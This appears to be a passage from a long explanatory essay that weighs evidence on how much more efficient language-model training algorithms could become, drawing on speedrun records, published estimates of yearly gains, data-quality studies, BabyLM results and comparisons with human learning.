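Autoresearch has become a benchmark in which contestants try to lower a small model's prediction error, measured in bits per byte of text. BestHub reports that a community project had reached 0.9372 and that Recursive's system lowered this to 0.9109. When the system started from a plain transformer trained with AdamW, it reduced the error from 1.059 to 0.9344. This reduction was about five times as large as its improvement on the community project's result, but the final error was slightly higher.

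The NanoGPT Slowrun instead limits contestants to 100 million tokens of text and lets them use as much computation as they like. They can therefore train on the same text many times or combine several models, both of which would usually be too slow for the speedrun. An improvement in the Slowrun may save data but use more computation, so it need not be a compute-equivalent gain.

These examples suggest that a slowdown on one task is weak evidence of how much room for improvement remains elsewhere. They do not show that the leading language models could still be improved 81-fold, because the tabular contest began with a simple teaching program that nobody had tried hard to speed up.

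### From a small model to large ones

By the six-operations rule, the NanoGPT record of early 2025 used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the computation used to train Chinchilla. Some improvements have carried over to larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the original GPT-2 of that size on a reasoning benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This reduced the cost by a factor of 2.5, while at 124 million parameters the same recipe was about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The two figures use different measures, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

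Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying he could outperform the original GPT-2 with a three-hour training run that cost about $73, around 1/600 of what OpenAI spent in 2019. Many of his latest improvements came from the speedrun, but part of the saving came from cheaper chips. His run took more than 100 times as long as the speedrun record on the same number of H100 chips.

Jordan concedes that other methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on token scores in record 18. The rules also exclude better training text and post-training, two areas where developers of large models can look for gains. Contestants test everything on one small model, so they would discard any change that helps only large ones.

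## Where did past efficiency gains in language models come from?

Most of the measured gains seem to have come from better training data and from a few changes that became more valuable as models grew. Estimates vary widely, but they usually imply that the computation needed for a given result falls several-fold each year. These yearly figures measure several different things, but not the number of new inventions, so they don't by themselves imply that the design space holds many more.

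### How researchers estimate a yearly gain

Researchers rarely retrain old models, so they usually infer progress from published results. A simple approach is to fit this formula to many models:

score = a + b × log10(C) + c × t

Here C is training computation and t is the release date in years. A tenfold increase in computation adds b points, and a year of progress at fixed computation adds c points. A year of progress therefore adds as many points as multiplying computation by 10^(c/b). If a tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points and a year adds 5, the yearly gain is 10^0.5, or about 3x.

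The effects of better algorithms and more computation are hard to separate because newer models also tend to use more computation. Suppose computation grows fourfold a year and scores rise by 11 points a year. If a tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points, the extra computation explains about 6 of the 11 points, and the yearly efficiency gain from algorithms is about 3x. If it adds only 7 points, the extra computation explains about 4, and the yearly efficiency gain is over 9x.

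The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. In their scaling law, each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training data by fixed amounts. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of almost 3x a year, or about 22,000x over the whole period.

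Their model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho now calls this assumption "clearly false" in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), a newsletter post for the research institute Epoch AI. He accepts Parker Whitfill's critique that the true rate could be much lower.

Later estimates are mostly higher, partly because they use benchmark scores and include some of the gains from post-training. In December 2025, Ho and others published estimates based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their main method gave 6x a year, but a regression like the one above gave 20x.

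The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI. Scher tracked the smallest amount of training computation any model had used to reach each of several benchmark scores, and measured how quickly that amount fell.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, after a later update of the data |
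| December 2025 study, main method | Capabilities Index | 6x | 2x to 50x across model families |
| December 2025 study, direct comparisons | Capabilities Index | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| December 2025 study, regression | Capabilities Index | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Scher | Least computation to reach a benchmark score | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) | 2x to 30,000x across score levels |

The estimate depends as much on which models are included as on the method. One forecaster's regression on the index gave about 20x a year for all models and 30x for those that set efficiency records. When the record-setters were further limited by excluding distilled models, which learn from the outputs of stronger ones, the estimate fell to 8x. Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

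### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would become if methods improved but computation stayed fixed. Analysts can measure catch-up progress directly by comparing the first model to reach an ability with later models that matched it using less computation. To measure frontier progress, they have to estimate what older methods would have achieved with far more computation than was ever used with them.

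Catch-up can be much faster. Ho's post for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took only 3% as much computation to train. That is a gain of more than 30x, but only if we ignore the computation used to train BERT. Copying BERT also does not show anyone how to build a better model. Followers also know that their goal is achievable, and they often know which methods worked.

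Scher's results also depend heavily on a few models. At one score level, the computation needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. At the next level up, it fell by a factor of 2, an estimate based on two models. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x.

Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, shift some of the computation from training to use. The evidence still suggests that catch-up is much faster than 3x a year, but we can infer much less from it about how far the best designs could improve.

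Even the lower figures are hard to explain by inventions alone. Ho points out that almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3. At 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

### One large change and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000x efficiency gain by testing individual changes. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

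| Modern component | Alternative | Gain from the modern component |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing numbers before each layer's calculation | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, which does not adapt its steps to each parameter | 1.67x |
| Rotary position codes | Sinusoidal position codes | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |

They also built a "retro" transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Based on the gains from each change separately, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times.

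The larger effect appeared when they trained models of different sizes. They fitted these scaling laws, in which C is training computation and 1.9 is the irreducible loss:

- Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093
- Retro transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089
- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The modern transformer has a larger scaling exponent than the LSTM, so its efficiency advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its computation. This is why the measured advantage grew from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. At the scale typical of notable models in 2017, the estimated advantage was about 77x.

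The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the later changes save a similar share of computation at every size. The AdamW optimizer likewise beat SGD by a roughly constant factor as models grew.

The efficiency gain from one other change, a new way of dividing computation between model size and training text, depended on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computation to make models larger. Under their rule, a model with ten times the computation would have about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, so each should roughly triple with ten times the computation. They trained Chinchilla, the model for which their rule is named. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that switching from Kaplan's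 rule to Chinchilla's improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but about 18 at 10^24.

They then estimated the efficiency gains from all these changes at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale they took as typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each change's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of total |
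|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might be worth only about 20x.

These totals are very uncertain, because the largest experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the estimates extend the trends by at least four orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% moves the total to between 485x and 35,860x, even if the measured results at 10^16 FLOP stay fixed. The two changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM, since few researchers have studied how to scale one.

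They may also have underestimated the gain from a third scale-dependent change, mixture-of-experts models, which they counted as 2x in their figure for other gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies, one of which found a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grew with computation.

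When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. For example, a developer might train the same mixture-of-experts design in larger models each year. The developer's methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer if the design's advantage over the transformer stayed at 2x. Much of the apparent progress could therefore come from using old inventions at larger scales.

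The switch to the transformer helps explain the efficiency gains in estimates that start in 2012, before the transformer existed. It explains much less of the gap between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

### What a small test can miss

A small test measures a design's efficiency at one scale, but developers need to know how its advantage changes with scale. Suppose a new design is only a third as efficient as the current one at 10^17 FLOP, but its exponent is 10% larger. Its relative efficiency would rise by about 26% with each tenfold increase in computation. A developer who tested it only at 10^17 FLOP would reject it, even though it would match the current design at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP and be twice as efficient at 10^25.

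Kaplan's mistake was similarly hard to see. At 10^20 FLOP, his rule wasted less than a fifth of the computation, a loss that poor tuning could easily hide. Finding the mistake required many expensive training runs.

Small tests can also favour changes that stop helping at larger scales. Ho's post cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas fail in this way. Repeating a test at several sizes gives some idea of the trend, but each larger test takes more compute, and the trend may change beyond the largest one.

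A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was more efficient than the LSTM. At around 10^15 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the computation in a NanoGPT speedrun record, it was already about eight times as efficient. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer is the largest known scale-dependent gain, although a small experiment would not have shown how large it would become. Some designs may start out worse than their predecessors and overtake them only at larger scales, but the transformer is not an example.

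### How much came from better data?

Training text has changed much more than model designs have. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with the newer Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to improve its benchmark scores. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably do far better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody considers that ability worth measuring.

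In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly. They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The oldest collection consists of web pages linked on Reddit, and the newest consists of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful.

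Losses measured on different texts aren't comparable, so the researchers scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0x gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7x. Together these would multiply to about 44x, but changing both data and recipe gave about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was much smaller than the separate gains implied.

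The result depends on what the benchmarks test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older Reddit-based text, probably because much of the Pile did not help with general multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also did only limited tuning of the recipes. They suggest that many changes to the recipes mattered mainly because they let developers train much larger models without failures, a benefit that a small experiment would not detect.

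Gains from better data may shrink at larger scales. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough computation it is best not to filter. If so, the 12.0x figure would overstate how much the same filtering helps the largest models.

Choosing better text still counts as an algorithmic gain. But most of Patel and Han's collections were selected from the same crawl of the web, and selections from a fixed stock of text can improve only so much. Developers can also create or buy new text, but measures of training computation leave out that cost. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

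Better data and scale-dependent changes probably explain different estimates of efficiency gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, points out in its comments that better training data only slightly improves a model's predictions of a fixed set of text. Ho and colleagues measured progress by such predictions in 2024, so better data is unlikely to explain much of their estimate of 3x a year. It could explain much more of the higher estimates based on benchmarks. Ho also thinks better data is the likelier reason that models kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little.

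### The dispute over a 1,000-fold gain

The LessWrong post argues that changes to the learning method itself, such as architectures and optimizers, have produced less than a 10x gain since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. It treats better data, longer inputs, post-training and adjustments to particular hardware as separate kinds of progress. Its author admits to having no experience training language models.

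As a check, the author considers Karpathy's recent model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about 1/600 of the original cost. Cheaper hardware might account for 6x of the reduction, better data for 8x, better learning methods for 5x and more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5x. The author chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600. They show that a small gain from learning methods is compatible with a huge fall in cost, but not that this split is correct.

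Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in 2025, guessing that methods were improving by about 4x a year. At a constant rate, that would be about 16,000x in seven years, although Amodei believed that progress had sped up. The post suggests that his figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication between them cuts the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Engineers who restore it to 60% have made a 1.5x improvement, but have only recovered what the company lost by expanding. One commenter collected figures that support this point. Large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025, with no large upward trend.

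The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six changes, while the field had produced more than 40. One of the paper's researchers replied that many of these came after the period the study covered. The post's author then raised the estimate for learning methods from 3–5x to about 10x.

LessWrong contributors had argued about the same question before Llama 4 was released. One claimed that improvements to the transformer since 2017 were worth well over 1,000x, citing examples such as activation functions, optimizers, data selection, faster attention and post-training methods. Vladimir Nesov replied that the gain was between 5x and 20x. He objected that half of the listed methods did not reduce the computation needed for training, and that many gains disappear at scale or fail to combine.

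Nesov's main evidence was Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's detailed report described a conservative design that, by his estimate, was only about five times as efficient as the original transformer. If methods 1,000 times as efficient as the original transformer existed, they would be 200 times as efficient as Llama's. A developer could then match Llama with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, for about $300,000, but nobody had come close.

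He also argued that the leading companies did not have secret methods worth 100x. They used about as much computation as Meta, so such methods should have put their models far ahead of Llama, but their models were only slightly better. The other contributor agreed that secret methods were probably worth no more than 2x, but suggested that the companies were searching only close to designs that already worked, and that automated researchers might find radical improvements further away.

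Later evidence supports each side on a different question. In Scher's analysis, Llama 3.1 405B was the first model with a reliable compute estimate to pass a certain benchmark score. The compute needed to pass that score then fell at a rate of about 210x a year over the following year. Nesov had stressed the lack of low-compute models, but by this measure they arrived quickly.

But these models do not show that methods worth 1,000x already existed when Nesov wrote. Newer models could learn from stronger ones, and some had reasoning training, which he had set aside as a separate kind of improvement. EXAONE 4.0, one of the models that determined the trend, has only 1.2 billion parameters and is unlikely to match Llama's breadth of knowledge, whatever its score on those benchmarks.

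Nesov's range fits the evidence on improvements to the learning method itself better than 1,000x does. Patel and Han measured a 3.7x gain from newer recipes between 2019 and 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues counted 2.6x from changes other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Both figures may be too low for the largest models, particularly if mixture-of-experts gains grow with scale, but for the true figure to be 1,000x, nearly all the gain would have to be undetectable in small experiments. The 1,000x figure is plausible only as an estimate of how much the training computation needed to reach some benchmark scores has fallen in total, including the effects of data, distillation and post-training.

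Nesov was probably also right about secret methods at the time. Ho notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training computation, possibly with help from distillation. This suggests that companies did not keep large advantages to themselves for long. But the companies may all have been exploring similar designs, so this evidence does not test the other contributor's view that better designs are very different from current ones.

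### Rare discoveries or few choices that matter?

A few changes produced most of the past gains, and there are two possible explanations. Large discoveries may be rare, in which case there may be more to find. Or the design space may have a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few choices affect performance much, in which case developers may already have made most of those choices well.

The Chinchilla correction fits the second explanation. It adjusted a single choice, the balance between parameters and data, and once that balance is right, adjusting it again can't gain much. The small differences in performance between activation functions, and between learning-rate schedules, also support this explanation. Few settings within the standard transformer still seem able to produce a large gain in pre-training.

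The transformer fits the first explanation better. Its gain came from a different way of combining information. A researcher in 2016 who measured how much each setting of an LSTM mattered could therefore have concluded that the design space was effectively small, and missed the largest improvement of the decade. Reasoning training is a more recent example of a new kind of design choice. Ho's post cites an estimate that it improved early reasoning models on some benchmarks as much as about 10 times more training computation would have, though their answers take more computation to produce.

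The transformer is only one discovery, which is too little evidence to predict when the next comparable one will come. If such discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, finding one in 11 years is compatible, at the 95% level, with average rates from one every two years to one every 400 years. The growth in research since 2017 makes an easily found successor less likely. Ho makes a similar point when he asks why nobody has already found such innovations if they are easy to find.

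One possible answer, from Forethought, is that some improvements become noticeable only in larger models. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers could hardly miss its advantage, even if they had overlooked it in small tests. Other designs may likewise show their advantages only in larger training runs. That would leave room for further large discoveries, but researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find them harder to make.

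## Do brains show that much better learning methods exist?

Human learning is good evidence that much better ways of learning from limited data exist, but weaker evidence that they would save computation. People learn language from thousands of times less text than large language models do. This argument for room for improvement does not depend on the size of the design space.

### Counting the words

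In the blog post *Headroom for AI development*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford estimates how much language a person takes in. Somebody who reads 300 words a minute, at 1.3 tokens per word, takes in 6.5 tokens a second. (The post gives the speed as "300 words per second", but its later figures match words per minute.) Speech is about half as fast, and people spend much of their time asleep or not using language, so Langford assumes an average of one token a second. At that rate, a person takes 31 years to reach a billion tokens. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many.

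The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds a larger gap in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Training on 10 trillion to 200 trillion tokens would be 50,000 to a million times the human figure.

The gap also appears in driving. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world as training, the total is three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

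### Evolution as earlier training

Langford answers the objection that evolution has already done most of a newborn's training by arguing that human DNA has too little room to store the results. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 35 million base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, and the two lineages split roughly 10 million years ago. If language appeared a million years ago and both lineages changed at a steady rate, the human lineage has changed by about 35 million / 10 / 2 = 1.75 million letters since then. Each letter holds two bits, so these changes can store at most 3.5 million bits, about five orders of magnitude less than the number of parameters in a large model.

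Some of what people need for language may be much older, so Langford also tries a more generous figure of a billion DNA letters, since about a third of human proteins are active mainly in the brain. That gives 2 billion bits, which is still too few by a factor of about 100. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes the same comparison with the whole genome, which holds about 700 megabytes. The parameters of a small version of Llama 3.1 need about 12 gigabytes of memory.

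These figures rule out people inheriting anything like a trained language model, but leave room for an inherited learning method, which could take up far less space than what it learns. Even 3.5 million bits, about 440 kilobytes, can hold the code for training a small language model. Patel suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions (the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce), while the equivalent of training the parameters happens within a lifetime. If so, the objection supports the existence claim, since AI developers want to find a compact learning method. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find one.

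The genome argument is weaker for simpler animals. Langford gives the example of *Portia*, a spider whose brain is about a million times smaller than a person's. It can plan a way to reach its prey and carry out the plan over an hour. He estimates that 100 million numbers could represent its neural connections. At 16 bits each, they would take 1.6 billion bits. A genome as long as the human one holds about 6 billion, so a spider could in principle inherit most of what it knows. *Portia* is therefore evidence that a small network can plan, but not that it can learn to plan from little experience.

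Langford's other example is a squirrel that finds its buried nuts after months of other activity. A transformer that kept everything in its context would have to hold billions of visual tokens to do the same. The squirrel presumably stores only a small part of what it sees, which suggests that a better form of memory is possible.

### What the senses add

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and counting this as training data can close much of the gap. Langford cites an estimate that people consciously process only about 10 bits a second, in which case the senses would add little. But he also tries assuming that a picture is literally worth a thousand words. The senses would then multiply the token count by a thousand, to a trillion by age 31, and the gap with GPT-4 would shrink from four orders of magnitude to one.

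*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) compares a three-year-old with Llama 65B, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per token. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 47 million waking seconds in three years. To receive as much data as the model, the child would have to take in about 474,000 bits a second, roughly the data rate of a low-quality video call. By this measure the child may receive as much data as the model, but a count of raw bits greatly exaggerates how much there is to learn, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical.

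The table compares these estimates with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

| What counts as a person's training data | Tokens | Model's data as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | 50,000x |
| Language by age 31 (Langford) | 1 billion | 10,000x |
| Language and senses by adulthood (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions | At most 1,000x |
| Language and senses by age 31, counted generously (Langford) | 1 trillion | 10x |

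Patel doubts that sensory data explains human intelligence, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but sensory data could still contribute to intelligence, since a deaf child can see, a blind child can hear, and both can handle objects.

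Better training text might also reduce how much of it a model needs. Microsoft tried to choose text more carefully for its Phi models, but the latest version Langford discusses still trained on 10 trillion tokens and was generally weaker than GPT-4. He thinks that more interactive ways of collecting data might help, but that researchers have hardly explored them.

### Training on a child's share of text

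In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Like the NanoGPT Slowrun, it limits data and not computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. Since 2025, however, the rules have limited computation indirectly. Models may read at most ten times their word allowance in total, including repeats, because the organizers had found that more passes over the same text improved results.

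The 2025 contest received 32 models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model has to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair of nearly identical ones. None matched Llama or people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Scores on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another study from the same event found that models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at recognizing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

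Year-on-year progress was slow. The best new entry in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by a version of the previous year's winner. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry scored 58.3, compared with 57.3 for the earlier method. Models trained with more computation did not reliably score higher in either text-only track. The most successful entries changed the architecture or the training objective, which suggests that better methods can help when data is scarce.

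The contest also let researchers test two explanations for children's success. In one track, models could learn from a larger model's feedback, somewhat as children learn from adults, but Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this does not yet work as well as ordinary training on text. Another track combined pictures with text, and its only entry scored 49.0 on the language tasks, below both baselines. The organizers may have made this track too hard by supplying images in a processed form, so the result is weak evidence against the value of sight.

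The 2026 contest adds a multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the same limits as before for the two English tracks. Entrants have already published some results:

- *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained on 100 million words that beat the contest's GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine benchmarks. It had the highest EWoK score in its track at the time, but that score was only 59.54%.
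- *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reuses the same layers several times to save parameters. After training on 10 million words, the 12-million-parameter model scored 71.19% on BLiMP, compared with 65.23% for a GPT-2 baseline ten times its size. Its EWoK score was 49.10%, no better than guessing.
- *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% in early May.

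Models can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but very little about the world. Children learn much of what they know about the world by living in it, so text alone may not be enough for any method. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, may also require more text than a child gets. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At one token a second, a person would need 79 years to get through even the lower figure.

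### Less data, but not less computation

A method that needs less data may need more computation per piece of data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Spread over a billion language tokens, that is about 10^15 FLOP per token. Chinchilla's training used about 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or six for each of its 70 billion parameters. On these figures, the brain does about 2,400 times as much computation per token, and its total is about 1.7 times Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

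The brain uses far less text than Chinchilla but no less computation, so a 10,000-fold gap in data does not imply a 10,000-fold compute-equivalent gain. The brain is more compute-efficient only if matching a person's abilities would take a model much more computation than Chinchilla's training run used.

Larger models also do more computation per token and learn more from each one. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models of the same kind might therefore eventually learn as efficiently as people. Patel replies that parameters and data reduce the loss separately in the Chinchilla formula, so no number of parameters can make up for a severe shortage of data. He calculates that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 10. For Chinchilla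 itself, the reduction would be about 4.4x, from 1.4 trillion tokens to 320 billion.

Trained on a billion tokens, a model of unlimited size would have a loss of about 2.93, much worse than Chinchilla's 1.94. Patel concludes that people follow a different scaling law. That seems likely, though the comparison is imperfect. Researchers fitted the formula to models that read most text only once, whereas people can revisit and think over what they have learned. People are also bad at predicting the next token, so their understanding of language does not correspond to any particular loss.

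*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains learn efficiently because they are extremely large networks trained at very high learning rates on small, varied and heavily filtered data. If this is right, developers could copy much of the brain's advantage by training existing kinds of network differently. But the proposal is still a hypothesis. It also predicts that such models would perform poorly until near the end of training, so a search that stopped unpromising runs early would discard them.

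### Forethought's estimate of the remaining distance

Forethought uses human learning as a milestone on the way to "effective limits", beyond which AI software could not become more efficient. It imagines an AI system that can replace every researcher at an AI company, and assumes that training it takes 10^28 FLOP and that the trained system does as much as a human expert with the same computation. The training figure is four orders of magnitude above the 10^24 FLOP of human learning. Forethought calls this a "very toy calculation" and widens the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

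The result depends heavily on the figure of 10^28 FLOP, which is an assumption because nobody has built such a system. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, the gap would be only two orders of magnitude. A system trained with 10^28 FLOP would also probably know far more than any one person, so part of the extra computation would have gone into that additional knowledge.

Forethought then estimates how far human learning itself falls short of the limits:

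| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of the same size | 10x to 100,000x |
| More of the learning spent on relevant subjects | 3x to 10x |
| Better teaching material | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Going further along the lines on which people already differ | 3x to 10x |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
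| Better coordination than human language allows | 3x to 10x |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI system and human learning gives a final range of 6 to 16.

Forethought says that its list of gains beyond human learning involves "a fair amount of guesswork", and it finds the effects of physical constraints and of a better learning algorithm particularly hard to judge. It also notes that the total would be far larger than any efficiency gain on record. The largest it cites for language models is two orders of magnitude in three years. Its estimates are of how much more capable a system could become with the same training computation, and it does not claim that developers could reach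 today's abilities with a trillionth of the computation.

The largest item on the list is also one of the most doubtful. Forethought treats the brain as a model with 10^14 parameters that trains on only 10^9 data points, one for each second of 30 years. Under Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model that size would train on 2 × 10^15 data points. According to the Chinchilla formula, a smaller model with more data could reach the same loss with far less computation, and Tamay Besiroglu calculated the saving at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

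But the same formula implies that a brain with so little data should have a loss of about 2.94. A well-proportioned language model could reach that loss with about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1% of the computation in one of Hugging Face's test runs for SmolLM3. People clearly understand language much better than such a model. Either the formula does not describe brains, or the count of data points omits most of what brains learn from, and in both cases the 4.5 orders of magnitude do not follow.

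Forethought acknowledges that the best balance for a brain may be completely different. One commenter on *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* also saw no reason to expect a formula for language models to fit human neurons or human experience. Without this item, the list comes to between three and nine orders of magnitude, all beyond what any brain has demonstrated.

### Would the brain's methods suit a computer chip?

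Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that software soon comes close to the best its hardware allows. He compares AI with video games, where each new generation of graphics hardware allowed better games and programmers usually took years, not decades, to exploit it fully. Even a very clever programmer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600. Cannell adds that evolution repeatedly arrived at similar brains in distant lineages, and that AI researchers then rediscovered the same general solution in neural networks. He therefore thinks there is unlikely to be a radically different, undiscovered design that is many orders of magnitude more efficient.

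Cannell's case is strongest against a sudden jump, his main target, and less convincing as a limit on gradual gains. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made training 31 times faster in under two years on the same kind of chips, so software can stay well short of what its hardware allows even after years of use. Evolution may also have repeated its solutions because brains in every lineage are made of neurons.

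Part of Cannell's dispute with Yudkowsky is about energy. Yudkowsky claims the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as the laws of physics require, while Cannell thinks no practical device could do much better. A computer that used less energy would be a hardware improvement, so this disagreement has no bearing on how much algorithms could improve.

Cannell's figures show why a method that works well in neurons might work badly on current chips. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, and each synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it. A high-end graphics chip can perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second but only about 10^12 memory operations. Matrix multiplication suits such chips because they can use each number many times after fetching it from memory.

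A brain-like method might need a new number for every operation. Keeping up with one brain would then take 100 chips, each using only about 0.1% of its arithmetic capacity. Over a billion seconds of learning, the same chips could have performed 10^26 FLOP of matrix multiplication, the upper end of Cannell's range for training a human-level system (10^24 to 10^26). Copying the brain's method could therefore occupy 100 times as much computing capacity as Forethought's figure for human learning suggests.

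Langford suspects that the brain may learn so well partly because its connections are sparse, with each neuron linked to relatively few others. If so, part of its advantage comes from a feature that current chips handle badly. But chips can also do things that neurons cannot. Forethought points out that signals in the brain travel slowly, that a synapse can respond only to nearby activity, and that different parts of the brain cannot share the same parameters. A method designed for chips might therefore learn better than the brain without resembling it, though the brain's abilities don't prove that such a method exists.

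### From a working example to a method

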